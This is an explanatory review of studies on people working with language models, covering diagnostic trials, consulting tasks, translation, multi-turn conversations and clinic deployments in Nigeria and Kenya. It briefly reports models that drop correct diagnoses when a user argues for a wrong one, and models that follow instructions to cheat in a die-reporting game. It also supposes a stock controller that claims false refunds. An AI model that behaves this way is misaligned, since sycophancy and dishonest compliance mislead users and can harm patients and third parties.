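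The last row of the table comes from Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*. The 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists in France, could list up to three diagnoses for each difficult case. Those in the AI group answered first, then saw a suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise their list. The researchers had generated the suggestions in advance, so the participants' skill at questioning the model can't explain the results.

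In 178 answers, the physician was wrong and GPT-5 was right. Physicians corrected 85 of these but rejected the model's correction in the other 93. Of the 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after a bad suggestion. The shortfall therefore came almost entirely from physicians relying too little on the model.

Before seeing the AI's suggestion, people in the AI group answered correctly 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% in the group that had no AI. The AI group may have tried less hard because they knew help was coming, or the groups may have differed by chance. Either way, the gain of 32 percentage points between the AI group's first and final answers overstates the benefit, which is 20 points when measured against the group without AI.

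*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since extended) describes a trial from April 2026 with a still newer model, GPT-5.4. The cases came from written questions that general physicians send to specialists. Each of 101 physicians wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 in a chat window, and two with any tools they liked. Plans scored higher for including actions that specialists considered appropriate and lower for including harmful ones, with more weight on serious consequences.

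Physicians wrote better plans with access to AI, but leading models alone still did better. Those who used AI exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with it per case. Wu and colleagues read the chats and found that GPT-5.4 had made many appropriate recommendations that the physicians left out of their plans. They calculated that if each physician had kept their own plan and added everything the model recommended, the merged plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' plans and the model's advice in the same chats.

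So the physicians knew useful things that the model had not mentioned, and together they could have done better than either alone. The calculation probably makes the merged plans look a little better than they were, because the automated grader was strict about actions that a plan implied but did not state. For example, a physician may have left out a follow-up call because any colleague would assume it.

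Physicians kept falling short of strong models in trials from GPT-4 to GPT-5.4. But each trial used its own cases and scoring, so the gaps can't be compared across trials. To measure the effect of an upgrade, a study has to give different models to people doing the same work.

### Thirteen models on the same tasks

In Merali's (2025) *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers each worked with one of 13 language models, assigned at random, or with none. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included revising a financial report, analysing a test of two versions of a product, and assessing contracts with suppliers. Experienced professionals graded the results out of 7. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if the grade was 5 or higher.

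Merali measured the models' quality by training compute, the amount of calculation that went into building each one. Merali also had models work alone on the analytical tasks, which people could complete without other software, and the same marking scheme applied. The models' grades rose by 0.51 points for every tenfold increase in compute, but the grades of people using the models didn't rise (*p* ≈ 0.85).

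| Analytical tasks | Model alone | Person using the model |
|---|---|---|
| No model | | 3.52 |
| Weaker models | 3.3 to 3.7 | About 4.3 |
| Strongest models | 5.0 to just over 6 | About 4.3 |

People with a weak model did better than the model alone and better than people working unaided. People with a strong model did no better than people with a weak one, and much worse than the strong model alone. At the estimated rate of improvement, a model that scores 3.5 by itself needs about 46 times as much compute to reach 4.35. Beyond that point, further improvements in the model did not show up in the work participants submitted.

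Merali concludes from averages that people improved weak drafts and damaged strong ones, pulling both towards their own standard. This assumes that participants with a strong model had an excellent draft on the screen, but some may never have asked for one. They may have requested only three bullet points about a contract, for example, and received just that, however capable the model was. The physician trials suggest that people also discard good material they have in front of them, since Bentegeac and colleagues showed everyone a finished suggestion and Wu and colleagues could check what the chats contained.

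Merali also suggests that people aim for a fixed standard and stop when they reach it. This is puzzling because the bonus required a 5 and the strongest models averaged at least that, so many participants could have earned more in less time by pasting in the model's answer. Perhaps they didn't recognise how good the answer was, or felt that, as consultants, they ought to contribute something.

The flat line also has a margin of error. If the 500 people were split evenly, there were about 36 in each model's group and in the group without a model, and only some of them did analytical tasks. The experiment could easily have missed a slight upward trend, though it is much less likely to have missed one as steep as the models' own improvement.

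The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found better results for open-ended work than for choices among fixed options, and in MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), Malone called creating new content one of the most promising uses for people and AI together. But Merali's participants also did open-ended work, writing reports and interpreting data, and with strong models they still did worse than the model alone. The earlier advantage may have depended on AI systems that were not yet good writers. Only 34 of the 370 results in the meta-analysis came from open-ended tasks, too few to tell whether the kind of work or the relative skill of people and AI made the difference.

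### Faster, but not better

Better models seemed to save people more time. Across all tasks, working time was 8% shorter for each year later that a model was released (*p* ≈ 0.04), or about two minutes on a 25-minute task. The reduction was 10.7% a year on analytical tasks and 4.8% on tasks that required steps outside the chat, such as making a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, though the 4.8% could be due to chance.

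This evidence is weaker than it looks. Merali assigned a release date of November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to people who worked without a model. If the line was fitted to their times too, some of its slope reflects the benefit of having any model at all, rather than a better one. The estimate based on compute, about 6% less time for each tenfold increase, could be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.31).

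Even so, having a model saved people a lot of time. Excluding bonuses, people with any of the 13 models earned 81% more per minute than people without one. A company that pays for consultants' hours may be happy with an upgrade that gets it a report sooner, though it shouldn't expect the report to be better.

The experiment probably understates what current models can do for people. Participants had a plain chat window with few tools, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The tasks were also short, while many real projects last for days and give people time to learn what a model is good at. But self-contained tasks favour the model working alone, because the instructions include everything it needs and people have no extra knowledge to add, such as a road closure missing from the brief.

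### Translators did improve with better models

A year earlier, Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, ran a similar experiment with 300 professional translators and found that better models did improve their work. The translators translated short texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, again using one of 13 models or none. For every tenfold increase in compute, grades rose by 0.25 points out of 7 and working time fell by 12.3%. Translators who had been slow on a first task without AI saved much more time (21.1%) than those who had been fast (4.9%).

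Having a model made little difference to quality. The average grade was 4.71 with a model and 4.51 without, a gap that could be due to chance. If grades rose by 0.25 for each tenfold increase in compute, people using a model with a tenth of the typical compute would have averaged about 4.46, slightly below translators with no model. Part of the upward trend may therefore come from the weakest models lowering grades, or at least not raising them.

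This suggests that the translators left more of the model's output unchanged. Their grades were low with weak models and high with strong ones, whereas the consultants and analysts got the same results whichever model they started with. Anyone who passes on a model's work benefits when the model improves, but also passes on all the mistakes of a bad one.

The experiments differ in several ways that could explain this:

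- A machine translation is already a complete version of what the translator has to submit. A consultant may ask for ideas or a paragraph and write the rest.
- A translator can compare a sentence with the original and see whether it is right. Judging whether a business recommendation is sound takes longer and may require expertise that the person lacks.
- Translators were more used to AI. They rated their ability to use it for translation at 4.18 out of 5, while participants in the later experiment rated their ability to use AI tools at 3.56.
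- The bonus for a translation required a 6 rather than a 5, so translators had more reason to aim high.
- The models were older, and the best of them may not have been far enough ahead of professional translators for people to hold them back.

The last possibility would mean that translators are at an earlier point on the same path as the consultants. Grades for the models' own translations could test this, but the translation experiment compared only people with and without models. It shows that a better advisor can lead to better work, but not how much of the advisor's improvement the translators kept.

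### A better system and a less careful person

The consultants and physicians seem to have made too little use of strong models. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested the opposite danger, that people rely too much on a good system. Like Athey and colleagues, he is concerned about effort, and his theory predicts that a better system can lead to worse results overall.

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications. They judged applicants' mathematical ability using data from an international test of adult skills, according to *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024). Some received recommendations from an algorithm, and the quality of the algorithm varied between recruiters. Big Think reports that recruiters with the better algorithm did worse than those with the weaker one. They spent less time on each application, followed the recommendations blindly,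 and didn't improve with practice. Recruiters with the weaker algorithm stayed alert and got better at working with it.

Carelessness doesn't always lower quality, though. Merali's participants would have scored higher if they had submitted the strongest models' answers untouched. Likewise, a recruiter who copies a good algorithm should do about as well as the algorithm. A company deciding whether to use the better algorithm as an advisor or a controller therefore needs to compare recruiters who use it with the algorithm alone. The finding that recruiters given the better algorithm did worse than those given a weaker one is a warning about advisors, but it doesn't show that the recruiters should have been more involved.

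It is also easy to overestimate how often people copy an AI's mistakes. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, a system based on GPT-4o displayed possible diagnoses as the doctor talked. In the rest, the system still produced diagnoses, but the doctor never saw them.

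When the model's suggestion was wrong, the doctor's main diagnosis matched it 57% of the time if the suggestion was displayed and 40% of the time if it was hidden. The 57% figure alone therefore overstates overreliance, because people and models often arrive at the same wrong answer independently. The difference between the two rates, 17 points after adjustment, could be chance (interval −3 to 37).

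Overall, the system raised the share of consultations in which the doctor listed the right diagnosis from 62.3% to 74.6%. Nearly all the benefit came from hard cases. On the easiest quarter of cases, doctors did about 8 points worse with the system than without it, although this comes from an exploratory analysis. Doctors with the system did not do significantly better or worse than the system alone.

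### Upgrading the model or moving it

Merali's analytical tasks come close to directly comparing the effect of a model's role with the effect of its quality, because weak and strong models each worked both with a person and alone. The figures below use a grade of 3.5 for a weak model and 6 for one of the strongest.

| Change | Effect on the grade |
|---|---|
| Replace the weak model with the strong one, person keeps the last word | None |
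| Replace the weak model with the strong one, no person involved | +2.5 |
| Remove the person, weak model | −0.85 |
| Remove the person, strong model | +1.65 |

Model quality and the model's role, as advisor or controller, each change the effect of the other. A company that upgrades the model but leaves the last word with a person gets faster work of the same quality. If it keeps the weak model and removes the person, quality falls. If it upgrades the model and removes the person, the grade rises from 4.35 to about 6. An organisation that bought a better model and saw no improvement in its reports would therefore be wrong to conclude that model quality doesn't matter.

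Merali's result and the inventory experiment therefore both suggest that it can matter a great deal whether a model advises or decides, but they disagree about which is better. Merali's result favours letting a strong model's output stand on analytical tasks, while in the stock game people who used the model as an advisor beat the model alone. The pattern in the meta-analysis may reconcile the two. In the stock game, people with only the old algorithm scored almost as well as the model, so they had a reasonable chance of telling when it was wrong. Merali's unaided participants were much further behind, averaging 3.52 while the models scored 6.

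A high average score also doesn't make a model safe to use without supervision. When Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four specialised medical tools on their cases, following the advice unchanged would have risked severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing would have risked it in 37%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a needed test. Goh and colleagues warn against using their results to justify diagnosis without a physician, because clinicians had already selected and summarised the information in every case.

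A person can fix a model's omissions without changing anything the model got right. Wu and colleagues' merged plans suggest that more of a strong model's work would be preserved if its recommendations stayed in the plan by default and the physician added to them. She would still need a way to remove dangerous advice, perhaps by giving a reason. Wu and colleagues calculated the result from existing answers, so they don't know how physicians would behave if the software worked this way. Physicians might add less if the plan already looked complete.

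## How information and intent are lost between person and model

The physicians who used GPT-5.4 left good recommendations out of their plans even though the model had displayed them. Information can also be lost earlier, when a person doesn't give the model the information it needs. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that found both kinds of loss.

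### Where a medical consultation goes wrong

Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom read scenarios that described symptoms as if the reader had them. They chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three groups each consulted a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites. A list of conditions counted as correct if it included at least one that a panel of four doctors considered relevant.

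| Who answers | Names a relevant condition | Chooses the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Model, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Model, in conversation with a participant | 66% to 73% | |
| Participant, after the conversation | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right action about as often as people with a model, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

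The first loss occurs before the model gives its advice. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 of them the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information. In nine of those 16, the participant never mentioned any further symptoms. The models made mistakes in fewer conversations. In two, the model gave a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more details. In two others, it focused on an incidental term, such as "Saudi Arabia". Two participants described symptoms of the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

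Thirty conversations are too few to show how much of the loss each cause explains, but missing information seems to be the more common cause. Some of the drop may also come from what people asked. The researchers asked the model directly for relevant conditions, whereas a participant who asks "Could this be related to stress?" will mostly hear about stress.

The second loss is larger. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, barely better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. They relied too much on wrong suggestions and too little on right ones. Participants would have scored 66% to 73% by listing every condition the model mentioned, because the scoring didn't penalise wrong ones, but a longer list wouldn't have helped them decide whether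 to call an ambulance.

### Why exams and simulated patients missed it

Bean and colleagues also gave the models 236 questions from medical licensing exams about the same conditions. The models usually passed, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using that model got the matching scenario right. An exam question contains all the relevant facts and usually a list of possible answers, so it doesn't test whether the model can get the facts out of a patient or whether the patient understands the reply.

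Simulated patients did not solve this problem, because they performed differently from real participants. The researchers had another language model read each scenario, consult the medical model and answer the two questions. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real participants. Their results also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did. They also did well at naming conditions in different scenarios from the ones where people did well. A model playing a patient probably reports symptoms more completely than a worried person does, and in much the same way each time.

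The three medical models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But the comparison between people and simulated patients also matters outside medicine, because most experiments on guiding a model simulate the person too. These experiments are better evidence of how a model responds to a given message than of what people would write.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

An underspecified instruction leaves out something the model needs. The shop manager might ask the model on Monday to keep enough sunscreen in stock, mention the road closure on Tuesday, and add on Wednesday that the shelf holds only 80 bottles. Each message is clear, but the model has to combine them.

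*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of task, such as writing a program or summarising documents. The researchers split each set of instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. Performance was on average 39% lower than when the models received the original instructions in one message. When the models received all the pieces together in one message, they kept 95% of their original performance, so rewording the instructions caused little of the loss.

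The models could often still do the task, but they no longer did it consistently. When Laban and colleagues repeated each conversation ten times, the models' best results were 16% lower than with complete instructions, while the gap between their good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. The models tended to guess missing details, give a full answer too early, and keep building on it even after learning it was wrong. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages, so in the shop they would forget about the road.

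In these conversations, the user always eventually supplied everything the model needed. Real people often don't, as the medical trial showed, so Laban and colleagues think losses in real use are probably larger.

Newer models handle some of this better. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested models in conversations where the user adds details, changes them, or moves on to a related task. The table shows the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 when each of these happened twice.

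| What the user does | Maths | Database queries | Web-style search | Fixing software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the full task at once | 99% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
| Adds details later | 96% | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| Changes details | 97% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
| Moves to a related task | 87.5% | 65% | 62% | 82% |
| Does all three | 80.5% | 71% | 57% | 80% |

Adding details later lowered GPT-5.5's maths score by only three points. In the earlier study, GPT-4o's score fell from 94% to 68% on problems from the same collection, although that study split the problems into more pieces. Late details still lowered search scores a lot, perhaps because the model had already followed leads based on an incomplete question. The software column covers only 50 tasks, so a four-point difference there amounts to two tasks.

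In maths and database queries, the hardest change was moving to a related task, which requires the model to keep whatever still applies and drop the rest. If the manager switches from sunscreen to umbrellas, the road closure still matters but the 80-bottle shelf doesn't.

Other recent tests also show losses, though the causes are less clear. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5 scored 75.2 on first questions and 59.0 on second follow-ups, but follow-up questions may be harder. *ToolTurns* (2026) reports a drop from 74.7% to 68.6% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 when the model used software tools over several requests, but the scoring left out evidence from earlier requests, so some good answers may have looked unsupported.

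The most worrying result for a controller that works for months comes from *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), in which six mostly older models revised programs over eight rounds as requirements accumulated. Depending on the model, between 40% and 73% of programs lost something that had worked earlier, and later rounds rarely restored it. A stock controller with the same weakness might handle the road closure correctly at first, then stop doing so after the manager mentions a bank holiday.

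### When the guidance is wrong

A model can also understand guidance correctly and give worse answers because of it. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model saw the case alone, with an expert's diagnoses and next steps, or with misleading ones. Every prompt included an instruction for the model to do its own analysis.

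Expert input made the models 20.4 percentage points more likely to list the correct diagnosis, and misleading input made them 5.4 points less likely. Some of the gain came from copying, since the expert's list contained the answer. The drop from misleading input ranged from almost nothing for Google's Gemini 3 Pro to 29.8 points for GPT-4o. The misleading input also included harmful next steps. Across 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps at least once, compared with 26% for GPT-5 and 11% for Gemini 3 Pro, both at their highest reasoning settings.

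A simulated clinician then argued with the model's diagnosis. GPT-4o switched to the correct diagnosis every time the clinician argued for it, but also gave up a correct diagnosis 97% of the time when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. GPT-5 with reasoning accepted only about 27% of the arguments for a correct diagnosis and about 6% of the arguments for a wrong one.

Suppose two stock controllers responded to a manager in the same way, and she objected to 100 of their orders. Each time, she was either correcting a bad order or mistakenly objecting to a good one.

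| Objections that are correct | Net good orders gained, compliant controller | Net good orders gained, stubborn controller |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | −38 | +4 |
| 50 | +2 | +10 |
| 90 | +80 | +24 |

A controller that rarely acts on a manager's objections wastes most of what she knows if she is usually right. If she is often wrong, a controller that readily follows her passes her mistakes on to the supplier. To judge how easy a controller is to guide, a company therefore needs to know how often its managers' objections are right, as well as whether the controller follows instructions.

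No single phrasing suits every model, either. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 abandoned a correct diagnosis 46% of the time when the wrong argument included reasons and 17% of the time when it didn't. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern. It abandoned the correct diagnosis 43% of the time when the argument included reasons and 74% of the time when it was a bare assertion.

### What people ask for when they needn't spell it out

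Vagueness can be convenient as well as accidental, because someone who sets only a goal doesn't have to say which methods she would accept. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this with a simple game in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants saw ten private die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so reporting a six every time paid best. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a machine to do it.

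| How the participant reported | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | About 95% |
| By writing a rule for each roll | About 75% |
| By choosing examples to train the machine | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

The results were nearly the same in a second experiment, where people could choose whether to delegate. The 15% probably overstates how many people intended to cheat, because any setting short of full accuracy counted as at least partial cheating, and someone might leave a dial near the middle without much thought. Still, the difference between the methods remained when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories.

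In a third study, 390 people wrote their instructions in ordinary language. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, roughly the same share as with written rules. There was no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than other people. About half of the human agents refused to cheat fully, although they were paid to comply, while GPT-4 and three other models overwhelmingly did as they were told. The most effective safeguard was a strongly worded ban on the specific form of cheating, placed in the user's message. It is hard to use widely because somebody has to think of each form of cheating in advance.

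A manager who tells a controller to "maximise profit" may find that it has claimed refunds for bottles that were never damaged. She can truthfully say that she didn't ask for this, and the company will struggle to tell whether the instruction was careless or deliberate. More specific instructions are easier to carry out correctly and leave a record of what she wanted.

### How advice reaches the person

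Advice from a model can also be lost, or do harm, depending on how the person encounters it. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), a study by the Behavioural Insights Team, tested this with 3,793 adults in the UK and US. One group had no model, a second could choose to chat with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a third had to send it at least one message before answering. A fourth group also had to send a message, but the model encouraged reflection instead of giving answers.

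Participants faced situations that often lead people to make poor decisions. In one, they had booked a hotel room for a meeting and then learned that a better room was available free. Among people without a model, paying a large fee up front instead of a small deposit made them 29 percentage points more likely to stay with the hotel, even though the money was gone either way. Among people who had to consult the model, the difference was 16 points. In another situation, a taxi driver took the more reliable route and was unlucky. This bad luck made people without a model 32 points more likely to choose the worse route next time, compared with 10 points for people who had to consult it.

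The optional chat didn't significantly reduce the effect of the hotel fee, and on the taxi question it did less than the required chat. A likely explanation is that people who don't see their mistake have no reason to ask for help. If so, an advisor that waits for questions will miss cases where the manager is confidently wrong. On the taxi question, plain advice also worked better than encouragement to reflect.

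Consulting the model worsened one bias, the decoy effect. Participants chose between a cheap online magazine subscription and an expensive one that included print. Some also saw a print-only subscription at the same high price, a poor offer meant to make the full package look good. This decoy pushed participants toward the full package only when they had to consult the model. In BIT's own tests, the model could correctly describe the decoy and still recommend the expensive package.

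These comparisons aren't entirely fair, because 94% of people without a model finished the survey, compared with 70% of those who had to consult one and 65% of those with the reflective version. The people who finished with a model may have been more patient to begin with. The help also didn't last. When BIT took the model away and asked new questions about sunk costs and decoys, all the groups did about equally well.

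Instead of waiting for a question, a model could watch the person work and speak up when needed, but current models seem to speak up too soon. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) showed human and model teachers the reasoning of a simulated student a few words at a time and let them interrupt once. On 30 brain teasers, the models interrupted 94% of the time, on average about a quarter of the way through, while the humans interrupted 74% of the time, about three quarters of the way through. The models also revealed the full solution in 14% of their messages, compared with 5% for the humans.

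When the models interrupted early, their messages turned 5.4% of the student's answers from right to wrong over a larger set of problems. This fell to 1.2% when the models saw the student's complete reasoning, and whether the answer was correct, before deciding whether to step in. A model advising the shop manager wouldn't know whether her order was right, so it couldn't match that figure. But it could let her finish typing, since an early interruption might make her forget about the road closure.

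Reasons can make advice more persuasive without making it more accurate. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social innovation. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*, 72 experts and 156 other volunteers screened 48 entries to a health competition. Some saw only GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail an entry, some saw the recommendation and its reasons, and some worked without AI.

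Screeners with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry. They followed the recommendations more often when these came with reasons, especially on subjective criteria such as quality. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, a conference version of the study by Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, adds that the reasons swayed subjective judgements at every level of expertise. Lane and colleagues found that screeners who engaged more deeply with the model's subjective rejections agreed with them more, particularly when the model gave no reasons.

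Without an independent measure of which entries deserved to pass, it is unclear whether the screeners chose worse entries. Greater agreement could mean that the model improved their judgement or merely replaced it.

### Showing fewer arguments

One way to reduce this loss is to choose what the person sees. In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, or whether a defendant would reoffend. Everyone received a prediction from a statistical model, and GPT-4 wrote a short argument about each fact in the case, such as education. Showing people all the arguments at once, or one by one in random order, did not significantly change their accuracy.

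The researchers then built software to select the arguments. It estimates what the person would decide alone, combines this with the statistical prediction to get a target answer, and shows the arguments most likely to lead the person there. It stops when more arguments wouldn't help. In a new experiment with 844 people, the software raised accuracy on the income task and reduced overreliance on both tasks, compared with showing the prediction alone. On the reoffending task, it led to higher accuracy than the other ways of showing arguments, but Li and colleagues don't report a significant gain over the prediction alone. People saw about three arguments per case instead of nearly five, and a further test with equal numbers of arguments confirmed that the selection itself mattered.

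If the method's software can work out a target answer that is usually better than the person's or the statistical model's, an organisation could use that answer directly. So steering the person towards it makes sense only if she sometimes has a good reason to resist. Li and colleagues also warn that anyone who controlled the target could use the same technique to manipulate decisions.

### Making a controller easier to guide

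When a model acts as a controller, nobody reads the arguments before the decision takes effect, so selecting arguments can't help much, and fixes have to improve the guidance itself.

The simplest remedy for lost information is to repeat it. Laban and colleagues had the simulated user restate all earlier instructions with every new one, which raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59.1% to 65.3%. Restating everything once at the end raised it to 76.6%, still well below the 90.9% the model scored when given the same list without the preceding conversation. Tack and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-5.5. After changes of task, stating the current request in full raised its accuracy on database queries from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% without any earlier conversation.

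The old conversation therefore does harm even when the model has a correct summary. A controller should probably receive a fresh, complete list of current instructions each week, without the messages that led to it. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) supports this with tests of models that look up documents. For some lookup methods, merging the conversation into a single request removed the loss completely.

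The model can draft that list, but somebody has to keep it accurate. When Tack and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 what the user currently wanted, it was right 98% of the time after two added details, but 82% after two changes of task. At that rate, nearly one summary in five would contain a mistake, so the manager should be able to see and edit the list before the model acts on it. For example, she might change "Road closed: 10% fewer customers until further notice" to "40% fewer customers until Friday".

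Her correction includes a number and an end date, which people often leave out of written guidance, as players in the stock game did. A number removes most of the translation noise assumed in the earlier variance example. It can also set a limit. If the controller may order only between 40 and 80 bottles while the road is closed, even a complete misunderstanding can't do much damage. Spending limits had a similar effect in the Beer Game.

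The list could also record how sure she is. When Lopez and colleagues' simulated clinician admitted to being unsure, GPT-5 recovered the ten points of accuracy it had lost to misleading input, and expert input remained just as useful. But even then, GPT-5 didn't reliably avoid repeating the most dangerous suggestions.

Another safeguard is to run the model 20 times and keep only recommendations that appear in more than half of the runs. Averaged over all models, this cut the share of potentially fatal suggestions that got through from 32.1% to 5.3%, while keeping 73.1% of the helpful ones. The improvement over ordinary use would be smaller, because the 32.1% counts any suggestion that appeared at least once in 20 runs. For GPT-4o, 29.6% still got through, because it repeated those suggestions in most runs.

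A list can't preserve something the manager never mentioned, so the model has to ask. Doctors interview patients because patients don't know which symptoms matter, and some participants in Bean and colleagues' trial did mention further symptoms when the model asked. Tests by Laban and colleagues suggest that models are too quick to answer instead of asking. In a shop with 4,000 products, the model can't ask about every order, but before placing any of them it could ask whether anything will be different next week. The manager would probably then mention the road.

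## What happens in real use

Most of the experiments so far used written cases, games or simulated users. In a working clinic or company, patients forget symptoms, staff are busy, and nobody has an answer key. Some evidence from real use comes from trials comparing work with and without a model. Much of the rest comes from companies' usage data or case reports on single systems, which show what people did but often not whether it helped.

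### Advice that clinicians liked

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested a model as an advisor during 660 visits to two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A health worker with a three-year diploma examined each patient and wrote a care plan. The model (GPT-4, according to the World Bank) commented on the plan, and the worker revised it. A physician independently examined the patient, provided the actual treatment, and then rated the original and revised plans without labels showing which was which.

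This controlled experiment measured the quality of the workers' plans, not patients' health, because nobody treated patients according to the plans. Workers changed the prescriptions in 54% of plans after reading the model's comments, but judges disagreed about whether the changes were improvements.

| Who or what judged the advice | Result |
|---|---|
| Health workers | It helped them give better care in 95% of visits |
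| Academic physicians reading the notes of 59 selected patients | 15.8 percentage points fewer plans with an error |
| Physicians who had examined the same 59 patients | 3.6 points fewer, which could be chance |
| Physicians who had examined the patients, all 450 rated visits | 0.9 points fewer, which could be chance |
| Laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia | No significant increase in cases detected |

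The physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, so the model had many chances to help. With its advice, slightly fewer plans left out a needed medicine (down 2.5 percentage points from 38%), but workers also ordered more tests that the physicians considered useless.

The laboratory results show that the advice was poor at picking out patients for testing. Workers added 27 anaemia tests, and one was positive. About 11% of the patients screened for anaemia had it, so 27 tests on randomly chosen patients would have found about three cases. For malaria, workers removed 30 tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. In the positive case, the model had advised confirming a positive test before starting treatment, but the worker deleted the test and kept the medicine.

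The workers did little to filter the advice. The model made an average of 3.8 suggestions per patient, and Abaluck and colleagues had GPT-5 compare each one with the physician's own plan. Workers followed 37% of the suggestions that would have brought their plan closer to the physician's, and 34% of those that would have taken it further away. The physician's plan is an imperfect standard, since physicians also failed to test most of the patients who had anaemia or a urinary infection. But if workers could tell good advice from bad, the two rates should have differed by more than three points.

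Suggestions about laboratory tests moved the plan away from the physician's more often than towards it (0.49 against 0.37 times per patient). Suggestions about recording symptoms and examination findings more often moved it towards the physician's (0.73 against 0.22). Better notes may partly explain why people who read the notes liked the revised plans more than people who had met the patients did. Abaluck and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to patients with high blood pressure. The academic physicians valued the extra treatment the model recommended for these patients, while the treating physicians may have doubted that the patients would keep it up or underestimated the long-term risk.

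A much larger project in Kenya also improved records without clearly improving patients' health. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, built an advisor called AI Consult for its clinical officers, who see patients without a physician. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians had to ask the first version for advice, and did so in only about 60% of visits. The second version checks the record whenever the clinician finishes a section. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell the clinician can ignore, or a red warning she must acknowledge before continuing.

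Penda had to experiment with when to run the check. It first tried running it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda also chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because it considered quick advice more important than the better answers of slower reasoning models.

Korom and colleagues, some of whom work for Penda or OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. This was a quality-improvement study, not a randomised trial. Physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool, and every clinician surveyed said it had improved the care they gave. When Penda phoned patients later, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others,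 a difference that could be due to chance.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues later ran a randomised trial at the same chain, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days in 2025. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but there may be a modest one.

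Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the records again preferred the work done with the tool. The odds that they considered the treatment plan appropriate were 1.7 times as high with the tool as without it. But clinicians with the tool were no better at prescribing antibiotics correctly or diagnosing high blood pressure.

Some patients surely benefited. A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch an infant's heart defect: "That child would have just gone home." But one such case barely changes an average over thousands of patients, most of whom have coughs and fevers. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients.

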